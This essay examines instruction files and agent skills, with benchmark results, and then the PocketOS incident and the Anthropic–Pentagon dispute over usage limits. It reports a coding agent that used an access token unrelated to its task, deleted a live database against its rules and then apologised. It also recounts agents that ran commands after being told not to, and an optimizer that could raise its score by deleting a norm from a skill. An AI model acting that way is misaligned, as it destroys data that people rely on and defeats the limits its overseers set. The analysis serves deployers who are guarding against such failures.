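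Meanwhile, Anthropic has been deleting general instructions. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. The two trends are compatible because a better model needs less advice on how to program but still has to be told facts about the organization, such as when the accountants close the books.

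### Rules that come from other departments

The ledger rule is the accounting department's, and the developers learned of it by accident. They know their own code very well but know other departments' work mainly where it has caused them trouble, and a team's instruction file will have the same gaps.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues describe an agent that must decide how to handle an invoice that doesn't match the order. The process diagram requires a clarification step. A written procedure allows price differences below 250 euros for preferred suppliers, but the procurement policy sends every difference on medical equipment to compliance staff. According to an article in the company's knowledge base, the responsible specialist at one subsidiary depends on the plant, not the type of product. An author from any one department could write a sensible instruction that the other documents contradict.

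Copying everyone's rules into every team's file also makes the rules harder to update. If three teams have copied the 250-euro limit and the company lowers it to 100, someone has to find all three copies. Kirchdorfer and colleagues would keep each rule once, with its source and purpose, in a store that all agents share. The department that owns the rule would approve any changes.

That arrangement is good for a limit on invoices. It suits a developer less when she has just broken the ledger and wants to warn the next agent, because she can add a line to AGENTS.md in a minute and an approval could take a week. Teams will probably keep writing such rules into their own files, but they can at least note which department each rule came from so that later readers know whom to ask.

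## Skills written by experts, by models and by optimizers

A team might let an agent write its own instructions, because a language model can produce a fluent page in seconds, while asking another department for its rules takes time. Instruction files that models generated from a team's code helped little, since they only repeated the code. Skills are a fairer test of how well models write instructions, because many describe general procedures, such as estimating flood risk, that are covered extensively in training data.

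A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and then the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run and reference documents. At the start of a task, the agent sees only the names and descriptions of its skills. It loads the instructions of a skill that seems useful and opens the other files as needed. If a good skill has a bad description, the agent may never open it.

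### The same tasks with and without a skill

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks with no skill, with a "curated" skill that people had selected and checked, and with a skill that a model had written for itself. The tasks resemble professional work, such as analyzing hedge funds' regulatory filings or scheduling factory machines around maintenance. A program grades each result as a pass or a fail.

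The figures depend on the version of the paper:

| | February 2026 version | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of agent software and model | 7 | 18 |
| Average gain from curated skills | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Range across combinations | 13.6 to 23.3 points | 4.1 to 25.7 points |
| Self-written skills compared with no skill | 1.3 points lower on average (5 combinations) | 8.1 to 11.5 points lower (3 combinations) |

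One task in the June version asks the agent to find US river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which named the US Geological Survey's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the software functions that compute it, they passed 68.5% of the time. A current model could probably already explain that distribution, so the skill helped mainly by specifying which method to use.

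Skills probably help less in everyday work than the average gain suggests. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and they took their skills from the best quarter of those available. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Reviewers required each "curated" skill to be correct and useful for similar tasks, but they banned machine-written text only in the task descriptions, so experts didn't necessarily write the skills.

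The two versions also tested self-written skills differently. In the February version, the agent wrote a procedure before starting the task. In the June version, the agent studied the task and wrote a skill in one session, using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and then attempted the task with that skill in a new session.

Some of the June failures had little to do with knowledge. The researchers examined 12 runs with two of the three agents, and in 10 of them the agent never looked at the skill. An unread skill can't help and shouldn't do harm, so this explains the lack of a gain better than it explains the loss. On one task, the third agent, Claude Code, spent so long writing the skill that it never got to the work itself.

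In other cases, what the model wrote in the skill was confidently wrong. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model wrote as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimeters, and both runs with that skill gave a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The file format doesn't record units, so the model was guessing, and only someone who knew the scan's origin could have supplied them. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the check to accept the millimeter reading too.

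Tasks with the longest skills gained the least. In the June version, tasks gained 19.0 points with compact skills, 21.5 with standard-length ones, 14.5 with detailed ones and only 0.7 with comprehensive ones, the longest category. Only five tasks had comprehensive skills, and the researchers didn't test long and short versions of the same skill, so something else about those five tasks may explain the small gain. Still, the result is consistent with evidence that models follow long lists of instructions less reliably.

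On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the curated skill. Often the skill prescribed a correct but overly elaborate method, and the agent gave up a simpler one that would have worked. The researchers recommend that skill writers state when a procedure applies and include a simpler alternative.

### What an expert may not know about the agent

An expert can also write a whole skill about things the agent already knows. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 17 of its 20 tasks from SkillsBench and examined the human-written skills that came with them. Some of these skills covered abilities agents already had and missed what made the task difficult, so they helped little even when an agent loaded them.

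The trip-planning skill, for example, mostly explained how to run a set of prepared scripts, which a capable agent could learn by reading the scripts. The hard part was fitting an itinerary to everything the traveler had asked for, so the researchers wrote a new skill about that.

Whoever wrote the original skill presumably knew the scripts well but hadn't seen where an AI agent went wrong. A travel agent, by contrast, might leave out how to weigh constraints because doing so has become automatic. Either would write a better skill after watching a few failed attempts.

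With the revised human-written skills, the agent passed 74.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% without any skill. Skills that models wrote by four different methods averaged between 27% and 31%. This gap overstates the human authors' advantage, because the researchers revised their skills to suit the tasks and confirmed that an agent could solve every test case with them. But the generated skills still helped, unlike in SkillsBench. One likely reason is that Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that agents usually failed without a skill, so a poor skill could lower the pass rate only slightly.

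Trip planning was an exception. The agent passed 40% of those cases without a skill and 60% with the new human-written one, but only 3% to 17% with generated skills. These figures come from just five test cases, but they agree with the researchers' broader finding that a rigid procedure can hurt performance on open-ended tasks.

### Documents and calculators

A skill can contain both written advice and working software, so a gain from using one may come mostly from the software. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, October 2026) separated the two effects in investment work, such as building portfolios and checking them against a client's limits. It compared eight models on 12 kinds of task, scored from 0 to 100.

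Skills that the agent wrote during the task raised the average score by 0.5 points, a difference that could easily be chance, and doubled the amount of text the models processed. Human-written documents raised the score by 5.6 points and software tools by 19.5. Documents and tools together raised it by 16.2, less than tools alone. The researchers attribute this partly to a limit of 12 turns per task, some of which the agent spent reading.

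Self-written skills did better in a smaller follow-up with four models, which removed a limit on document length. Models scored 3.9 points higher with them than with no skill, but still 6.6 points lower than with human-written documents. The people who wrote those documents had also designed the test, an advantage that a model writing in the middle of a task doesn't have.

The advantage was especially large in one task, where agents had to name a portfolio's main risks and documents raised the score from 2.3 to 38.2. But the document listed the four labels that the scoring program accepted, and without it agents often used sensible labels of their own, which earned no points. Bek and colleagues therefore don't count the whole gain as financial knowledge. The result is still realistic for a deployer, because workplaces also have their own labels, such as B7.

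### How an optimizer rewrites a skill

A model that writes a skill in one go never finds out whether it works. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞* (read "skill infinity"), describe a method that lets it find out. The method starts from a skill that only identifies the task and gives generic advice. An optimizing agent then repeats these steps:

1. It reads the record of earlier versions, their scores and the reasons for past choices.
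2. It has another agent try practice tasks with the current skill and studies what went wrong. It may read the tests and the reference solutions for these tasks.
3. It writes one or two new versions. With each, it records what it observed, what it changed, what should improve and what result would prove the change wrong.
4. It has the new versions scored on a separate set of tasks.
5. A reviewer, which is a fresh agent that hasn't seen the optimizer's reasoning, rejects any version that makes no real change, that agents never load or that is unusable as written.
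6. The optimizer picks the version to continue from, or stops. In the main experiment it could write at most four new versions of a skill.

In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, plus a combined file for each group of parts. With the starting skill, all 60 single parts passed, but a combined file had the wrong shape. The optimizer compared the agent's program with the reference solution and found that the agent had assigned some parts to the wrong group and ignored each group's position in the scene. It added a rule to the skill for each mistake, along with a script that applied both rules. With the new version, the agent passed all five final test runs.

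The infinity sign refers to a second loop. The six steps are written down as a skill, and the optimizer can revise that skill by the same procedure. In one revision, it added a rule that it may choose a new version that scores no better than the old one only if the test run shows progress on the failure the new version was meant to fix. The pass rate on SkillsBench tasks was 55.9% without the second loop and 60.7% with it, compared with 56.4% for curated skills. Skills that the model wrote for itself without this feedback scored 42.9%, still slightly below using no skill. All these results are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

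| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Curated skill | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
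| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Without the five mathematics tasks, the optimized skills' overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to just over one. In finance and cybersecurity, agents did no better with the optimized skills than with no skills. The overall lead persisted when Tao and colleagues switched to another model and then to other agent software, but the curated skills did better in natural science every time.

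The comparison also gives the optimizer an advantage. SkillsBench required people to write curated skills without reference to the tests, whereas the optimizer had access to tests and solutions for its practice tasks. A company with good tests would want the optimizer to use them. But the result shows only that a model with tests, solutions and several attempts can write better instructions than people who couldn't consult the tests, not that it has more expertise than a specialist in flood statistics or 3D files.

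### Norms that no test contains

The optimizer ranks skills by a score. For a skill s and a set of tasks T, the score is

S(s; T) = average over all tasks t in T of r(s, t)

where r(s, t) is the average reward over repeated runs of task t with that skill. The reward comes from an automatic check. If the check ignores some norm, a skill that respects the norm and one that violates it can get the same score, and the loop has no reason to prefer either.

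The problem would be worse in the kitchen shop. Suppose the product manager uses old refund requests as practice tasks and bases the success check on her own rule, so a run succeeds if the agent pays every valid claim of up to 50 dollars. An agent would earn the full reward for paying the customer with the B7 account and nothing for refusing. If a billing clerk had already added a line about B7 to the skill, the optimizer could raise the reward by deleting it.

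Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only where an automatic check can compute rewards reliably. Much of a deployed agent's work has no such check, or has one that covers only part of what matters.

Bek and colleagues observed checks that missed an agent's mistake because they relied on the agent's earlier output. They had GPT-4.1 take a client's mandate (the limits on how the client's money may be invested) through nine steps, from reading the mandate to adjusting the finished portfolio. When every step received correct inputs, all the portfolios met the mandate. When the agent worked from its own earlier output, none of the 33 did. In the first step it had rewritten the mandate in a form that the next program couldn't fully read, so several limits were lost. The later steps compared the portfolio with this damaged version and reported no problems. The test covered one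 model and one mandate, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. But the researchers found the error only because they had kept the client's original mandate and checked against it. The shop can't do the same for the B7 rule, because it has no original text.

Once somebody who knows the norm marks a violation, the loop can use that label. If the clerk labels the 38-dollar refund as wrong, the optimizer can search the account and may well find the code. It might also produce a rule against refunding kettle lids, or one that calls for caution with purchases nine days old, since one marked case fits many rules. The clerk could mark 20 more cases, but writing one sentence about B7 would be quicker.

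A good reply to all this is that the knowledge may already be in the company's records. Before the shop had an agent, its staff handled refunds. If the logs contain 200 requests from B7 accounts and staff held every one, a model could find the pattern without interviewing anyone. Each time a supervisor reverses a decision, the model gets another example. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, describes a system that already learns how to use phone apps from people's demonstrations. A model could also read far more logs than any consultant and might find habits the staff had never noticed.

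The reply is right about norms that leave a clear trace, and B7 could be one of them. The evidence on learning from corrections is encouraging but limited. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds on office tasks such as filling in court forms. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model could only review its own work, but kept rising when it could question a simulated teacher. However, the teacher could consult the human-written skill, so someone had already put the knowledge into words. Across all tasks and models, with fewer rounds, skills from the teacher method did slightly worse than those from self-review.

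More examples don't always help either. In another test on the office tasks, the same model wrote skills from one, three and five examples. Agents passed 57% of the time with the skill based on one example, and less than 30% of the time with the skills based on three or five. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model wrote vaguer advice to cover every example.

Logs also record what people did but not why. The shop's logs might show that staff never pay B7 accounts and that they rarely pay on Fridays. The first is a legal precaution, but the second could be only because half the billing office works part-time. A model that turned both into rules would make customers wait over the weekend for no reason. Once the agent takes over, new logs mostly record its own decisions, so a pattern in them may only be an old mistake repeated. Corrections still come in, but the first one about B7 might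 come from the shop's lawyers, after the other side has cited the refund in court.

A sensible use of the logs would be to have a model list the patterns it finds and ask the billing office which are rules. This would take less work for the clerk than an open interview, even if a model conducted the interview.

The clerk could contribute a test case instead of writing any of the skill. In the test, an account has code B7 and the correct result is no refund. An optimizer could then find wording that makes the agent pass, and try new wording whenever the model changes.

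## The PocketOS database deletion: knowledge split among four companies

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental companies, despite written rules against destructive actions. The kitchen shop can write a test for the code B7 because one of its own clerks knows what it means, but PocketOS depended on facts that other companies held.

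### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X on Saturday, April 25. He writes that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", which was Friday, April 24. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the deletion one day later.

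The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the US company Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. When it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

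On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway could in fact restore the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But the recovery took two days in all, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database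 in nine seconds*, and Crane says he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes. Most of the outage apparently passed before anyone who knew about the disaster backups took up the case.

Railway then changed its API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. Customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as they already did in Railway's online dashboard, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Railway also promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

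### Who knew what

Four companies had written rules for the agent or set defaults that affected it. Anthropic trained the model and wrote its constitution. Cursor supplied the system prompt and decided which actions need a person's approval. PocketOS added project rules for its own code. Railway decided what a token permits and what happens when a deletion request arrives, but it gave the agent no instructions.

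| Did the company know... | Anthropic | Cursor | PocketOS | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what the token permitted? | No | No | No | Yes |
| where the backups were? | No | No | No | Yes |
| which data was live? | No | No | Yes | Only from customers' labels |
| what the agent was likely to try? | Partly | Partly | Apparently not | Apparently not |

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete live data. He claims customers had no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying Railway offered narrower tokens, including some for a single project or environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broad token the easiest to get.

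Even with a careful choice of token, Crane might still have ended up with one that could delete the database. None of the three kinds that Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of action, such as changing domains, and a token for live domains has to work in the live environment.

Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane didn't know this, according to Information Age.

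Even within Railway, not everyone seems to have known how deletion worked. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume that disappeared on April 13, 11 days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the dashboard. Yet Crane quotes Cooper as first responding to the PocketOS deletion by saying that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

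Railway's API deleted immediately because automated scripts had long relied on it to carry out their requests. Abdelwahab notes that a person who runs such a command knows why. That was a reasonable assumption until agents began sending the requests.

Anthropic had the best idea of what the agent might try. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, it noted more "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, though not enough to affect its release assessment. The American Bazaar reports that in tests the model sometimes found and used other people's access tokens. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April report on a newer model, gives Opus 4.6 a failure rate of 8.2% on a test of destructive actions in live systems, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. A company connecting the model to live data would want to know these figures, though they don't measure how often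 it does damage in everyday work. Anthropic's April report is more than 100 pages long, and few people who set up coding agents at small firms are likely to read it.

### A broken rule and a missing rule

The kitchen shop's trouble with B7 comes from a missing rule. In other cases, a rule covers the situation and the agent breaks it anyway. Both failures occurred at PocketOS, and they need different remedies.

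In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly broke a rule when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and a better author could hardly have made that instruction clearer.

The PocketOS case is less clear. The agent later quoted a rule from its instructions that forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and a deletion request to Railway isn't a git command, so the agent didn't literally break this rule. But a sensible colleague would understand that a ban on destroying the code's history also rules out destroying the customers' data. The agent also quoted a blunt rule against guessing, which it seems to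 have broken. Crane says PocketOS also had its own explicit safety rules, but he doesn't quote them.

Changing "git commands" to "commands" would have been an easy improvement that required no special knowledge, but it might not have been enough. Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

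The missing rule was harder to write. It might have read: "Use only the credentials named in this file. The Railway token can immediately delete live data, along with its backups." Nobody at PocketOS could have written the second sentence, because nobody there knew it was true. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the company's rules depended on false assumptions about the world. PocketOS assumed that a token for domains could change only domains, and that its backups would survive the loss of the database. A coding agent can sometimes find an unwritten agreement in the code it works on, but PocketOS's code probably didn't show how Railway's tokens worked.

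Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. With that knowledge, the most useful step would have been to remove the token, and the second best would have been to write a rule about it.

Writing the first sentence of the missing rule takes no knowledge of Railway, only some idea of what an agent does when it gets stuck. Anthropic and Cursor knew more about that than PocketOS did, so they were better placed to supply the rule as a default, much as OpenAI's Model Spec does with its guidance on side effects. An agent can fail to follow a default too.

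### The agent's explanation

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, hadn't checked, hadn't read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* concludes from it that the AI knew it was going against its guidelines and went ahead anyway.

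The agent's answer is weak evidence for that. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents sometimes say what will please the user. By then the conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question from the man who had lost his data. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely reply, whatever caused the deletion.

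Crane could check parts of the agent's answer against his records, such as what it did and which rules it had, but why it acted as it did is much harder to check. The agent may have lost track of the rule during the task, thought it applied only to git, or assumed that the volume held disposable test data. Shorter instructions might help in the first case, better wording in the second, and a clear label on the volume in the third. The agent's answer points to the third, but a model could write the same sentence in any of the three cases.

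Reasoning that the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though still incomplete. Anthropic's April report cautions that the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, may leave relevant things out of its written reasoning. PC Gamer's reading is possible, since Anthropic later found signs that another model, Mythos 5, was aware that its destructive actions were transgressive while it was taking them. But Anthropic found these signs by analyzing the model's internal activity, which a deployer normally can't do. A deployer could instead recreate the situation many times in a safe copy, with different wordings of the rule, and count the deletions.

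Apologies like this one are not unusual. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized.

### Whether PocketOS or its vendors were at fault

Many people who read Crane's post blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reports. He certainly didn't mean to give it access, but Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* explains that by default the company's agents run on the user's own computer and can read any file and run any command that the user can. Anyone who runs one on a machine with a live token therefore gives it access to the token. Crane later accepted part of the criticism, telling critics that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer".

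Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, goes further and writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Crane's account contradicts this. The test environment offered little protection, though, because nothing stopped an agent working there from reaching live data.

It is also unclear whether anyone approved the command. According to an October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security*, every terminal command needed the user's approval by default, but users who accepted the risk could turn this requirement off. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned it off. If it had, the critics have a strong point. Otherwise, either someone approved the deletion without understanding it or Cursor's safeguard failed.

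Crane thinks the vendors promised protection they didn't provide, and compares this to paying for airbags that turn out not to exist. Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying live systems. The day before the deletion, Railway promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

The complaint seems stronger against Railway than against Cursor. Cursor's documentation warned that its list of pre-approved commands was not a security control. Railway's dashboard gave customers a 48-hour safety net, but only those who read the documentation closely would have learned that it didn't cover the API. PocketOS made two ordinary mistakes: it left a powerful token on a computer and kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway's design let one request turn those mistakes into a two-day crisis for dozens of people who didn't know the token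 existed.

### Enforced permissions instead of written rules

Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that limits on destructive actions belong in the software that carries them out. He wants tokens restricted to particular operations and a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Cursor's documentation supports his general point. It calls rules "suggestions, not guarantees" and advises customers to back up essential ones with enforcement.

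Enforcement is the natural remedy for a broken rule, and it can also compensate for a missing rule. Railway's 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's data even if no one at PocketOS knew what the token permitted, because Railway, which did know, would have built the protection.

But somebody still has to know what to enforce. Cursor lets teams write hooks, small programs that inspect a command before it runs and can block it. Its documentation gives an example that blocks the standard database command for deleting tables. A PocketOS engineer could have installed that hook and felt safe, but the agent's web request to Railway contained no such command. To block the request, the engineer would have had to know that Railway's API accepted it.

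Cursor says that asking a person to approve everything makes the work so tedious that most teams prefer hooks. Its newer default runs pre-approved commands, isolates others when it can, and sends the rest to a language model that judges whether each is safe and fits what the user wants. That saves people time, but the model may also lack information about what an unfamiliar token permits.

Permissions also can't rule out every harmful deletion. An agent whose job is to clear out old test databases needs to be able to delete some things, and a 48-hour delay protects only customers who notice the mistake in time. Written rules are still useful for telling an agent which permitted actions make sense. For the token, though, the most useful text might have been a warning to Crane, when he installed Cursor, that the agent could use any key it found on his computer.

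## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a developer's limits against a deployer's rules

Missing information caused much of the damage at PocketOS but mattered much less in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, and Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses. Each knew what the other wanted, but they disagreed about who should decide which uses to allow.

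### The demand and the deadline

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed account of what went wrong, drawing on emails and testimony from both sides.

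Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the department to allow work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" (the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision). In fall 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

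The demand soon became general policy. In a January 9 memorandum on AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security and designate the company a supply chain risk, or treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law he could use to make Anthropic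 supply it without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls unprecedented. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

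Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three measures while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

### A contract term, a usage policy and a trained behavior

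A developer can limit what people do with its model in several ways, and the two sides sometimes argued about different ones.

| Kind of limit | Example | How it works | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Claude refuses a request | The model acts on its training | Not in the contract talks, but the department raised it in court |
| Usage policy | Anthropic prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Customers agree to follow it | Yes |
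| Contract term | The department may use Claude for all lawful purposes | It binds both parties, and a court can enforce it | Yes |

A usage policy is the developer's list of what its customers may not do. It becomes part of a contract when a customer agrees to it. The department wanted to replace the last two prohibitions in Anthropic's policy with a contract term allowing any lawful use.

Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see the department's requests to Claude. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the department would have broken its agreement, but Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. The two prohibitions limited what people could use the model for, whereas Anthropic's constitution is meant to shape Claude's own behavior.

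An earlier problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did concern the model's behavior. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The order doesn't describe them, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask questions about diseases, including questions that would look suspicious coming from a stranger. Claude's defaults were written for the general public and didn't suit a specialist agency. When Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the CDC and its suppliers to allow the work.

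In court, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's "moral and policy judgments". A vendor's update can change a system a great deal, as Tessa's operators had learned. But the department tests every new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before using it, and decides when to install it. These tests could miss a deliberately hidden behavior, but Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that they were inadequate or that Anthropic planned any such secret training.

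The government also said it had this worry regardless of its contractual rights. Signing the clause therefore couldn't have removed the worry, because a promise to allow all lawful uses doesn't show what a company has trained into its model.

### What Anthropic claimed to know

In a January email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running its operations. Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

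This argument from knowledge is strong, but Anthropic knew only part of what mattered. Suppose the department wanted Claude to distinguish military trucks from ambulances in drone images. Anthropic might know how often Claude misreads a blurred image. Officers would know how often their images are blurred, what other checks they have and how quickly they must act. Neither could estimate the danger alone, and Anthropic couldn't watch the department's tests. The argument could also stop applying, because a later model might be reliable enough.

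Anthropic's case against mass surveillance was partly technical too. It warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an analyst might ask an agent to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and get back files on hundreds of Americans who had once emailed the same travel agency.

The larger argument was about the law. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible with surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency may lawfully hold far more records than its staff could ever read, which limits what it can learn about most people even though no law sets that limit. An AI agent that reads all the records would remove the limit without anyone breaking a law. In requirements engineering terms, the law relies on an assumption about the world that is no longer true.

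Anthropic is well placed to notice this, but it can't determine the new limit from its knowledge of Claude, because the limit depends on how a country weighs privacy against security. The company also said that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". A supplier could decline work for that reason even if its model were perfectly reliable and the law were up to date.

### What the department claimed to know and to decide

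The department knows its missions, its rules of engagement (its orders on when troops may use force) and the law that governs them. Anthropic's staff know little of this, and much of it is secret. An "all lawful uses" standard leaves the details to people who have that knowledge.

Its main argument was about authority. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Amodei agreed in public that the department makes military decisions and private companies don't. He and Hegseth disagreed about whether a restriction on a product is a military decision.

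Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If so, an officer in an emergency might have had to explain a secret mission to a software supplier and wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The objection still has some force, because no one writing a prohibition can foresee every case, so somebody has to be able to grant exceptions quickly.

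An "all lawful uses" rule adds no limits where the law sets none, as Anthropic argued about surveillance. The department's own lawyers would also usually be the first to decide what is lawful, and outsiders would rarely learn what they decided. An advantage of the rule is that Congress could tighten the limits for every supplier at once by changing the law, whereas Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic's customers.

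The argument from elections is also stronger on surveillance than on reliability. Elected officials have a good claim to decide how much risk to accept, but they need the developer's help to judge how large the risk is.

### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth's memorandum applied to AI contracts in general, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo that Lin describes, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed to was "safety theater".

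Amodei was talking about a rival on a very bad day, so his account is weak evidence about how well the safety layer works. But if "safety layer" means software that checks or blocks requests, it is a different kind of limit from Anthropic's. A developer could sign a contract allowing all lawful uses and still supply a system that refuses some of them. The customer might then discover the limits only when the system refuses a request, as the CDC did. Anthropic's two prohibitions were at least in writing before anyone relied on the model.

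### Lacking knowledge and lacking authority

Suppose the kitchen shop's billing clerk explains B7 to the product manager. She replies that she would rather refund 38 dollars to an opponent in a lawsuit than have him complain online about a broken kettle, but the lawyers still object. Everyone now has the same facts, so another interview or a better test won't settle the disagreement. Somebody with authority over both departments has to decide.

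One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the disagreement would disappear if each side knew everything the other knew. The disagreement over autonomous weapons might have shrunk considerably, since better evidence about Claude's errors could have persuaded one side or the other, but the one over surveillance probably would have remained. Anthropic and the department have no common boss, so if neither gives way, they can stop working together, or a legislature can make a rule for both.

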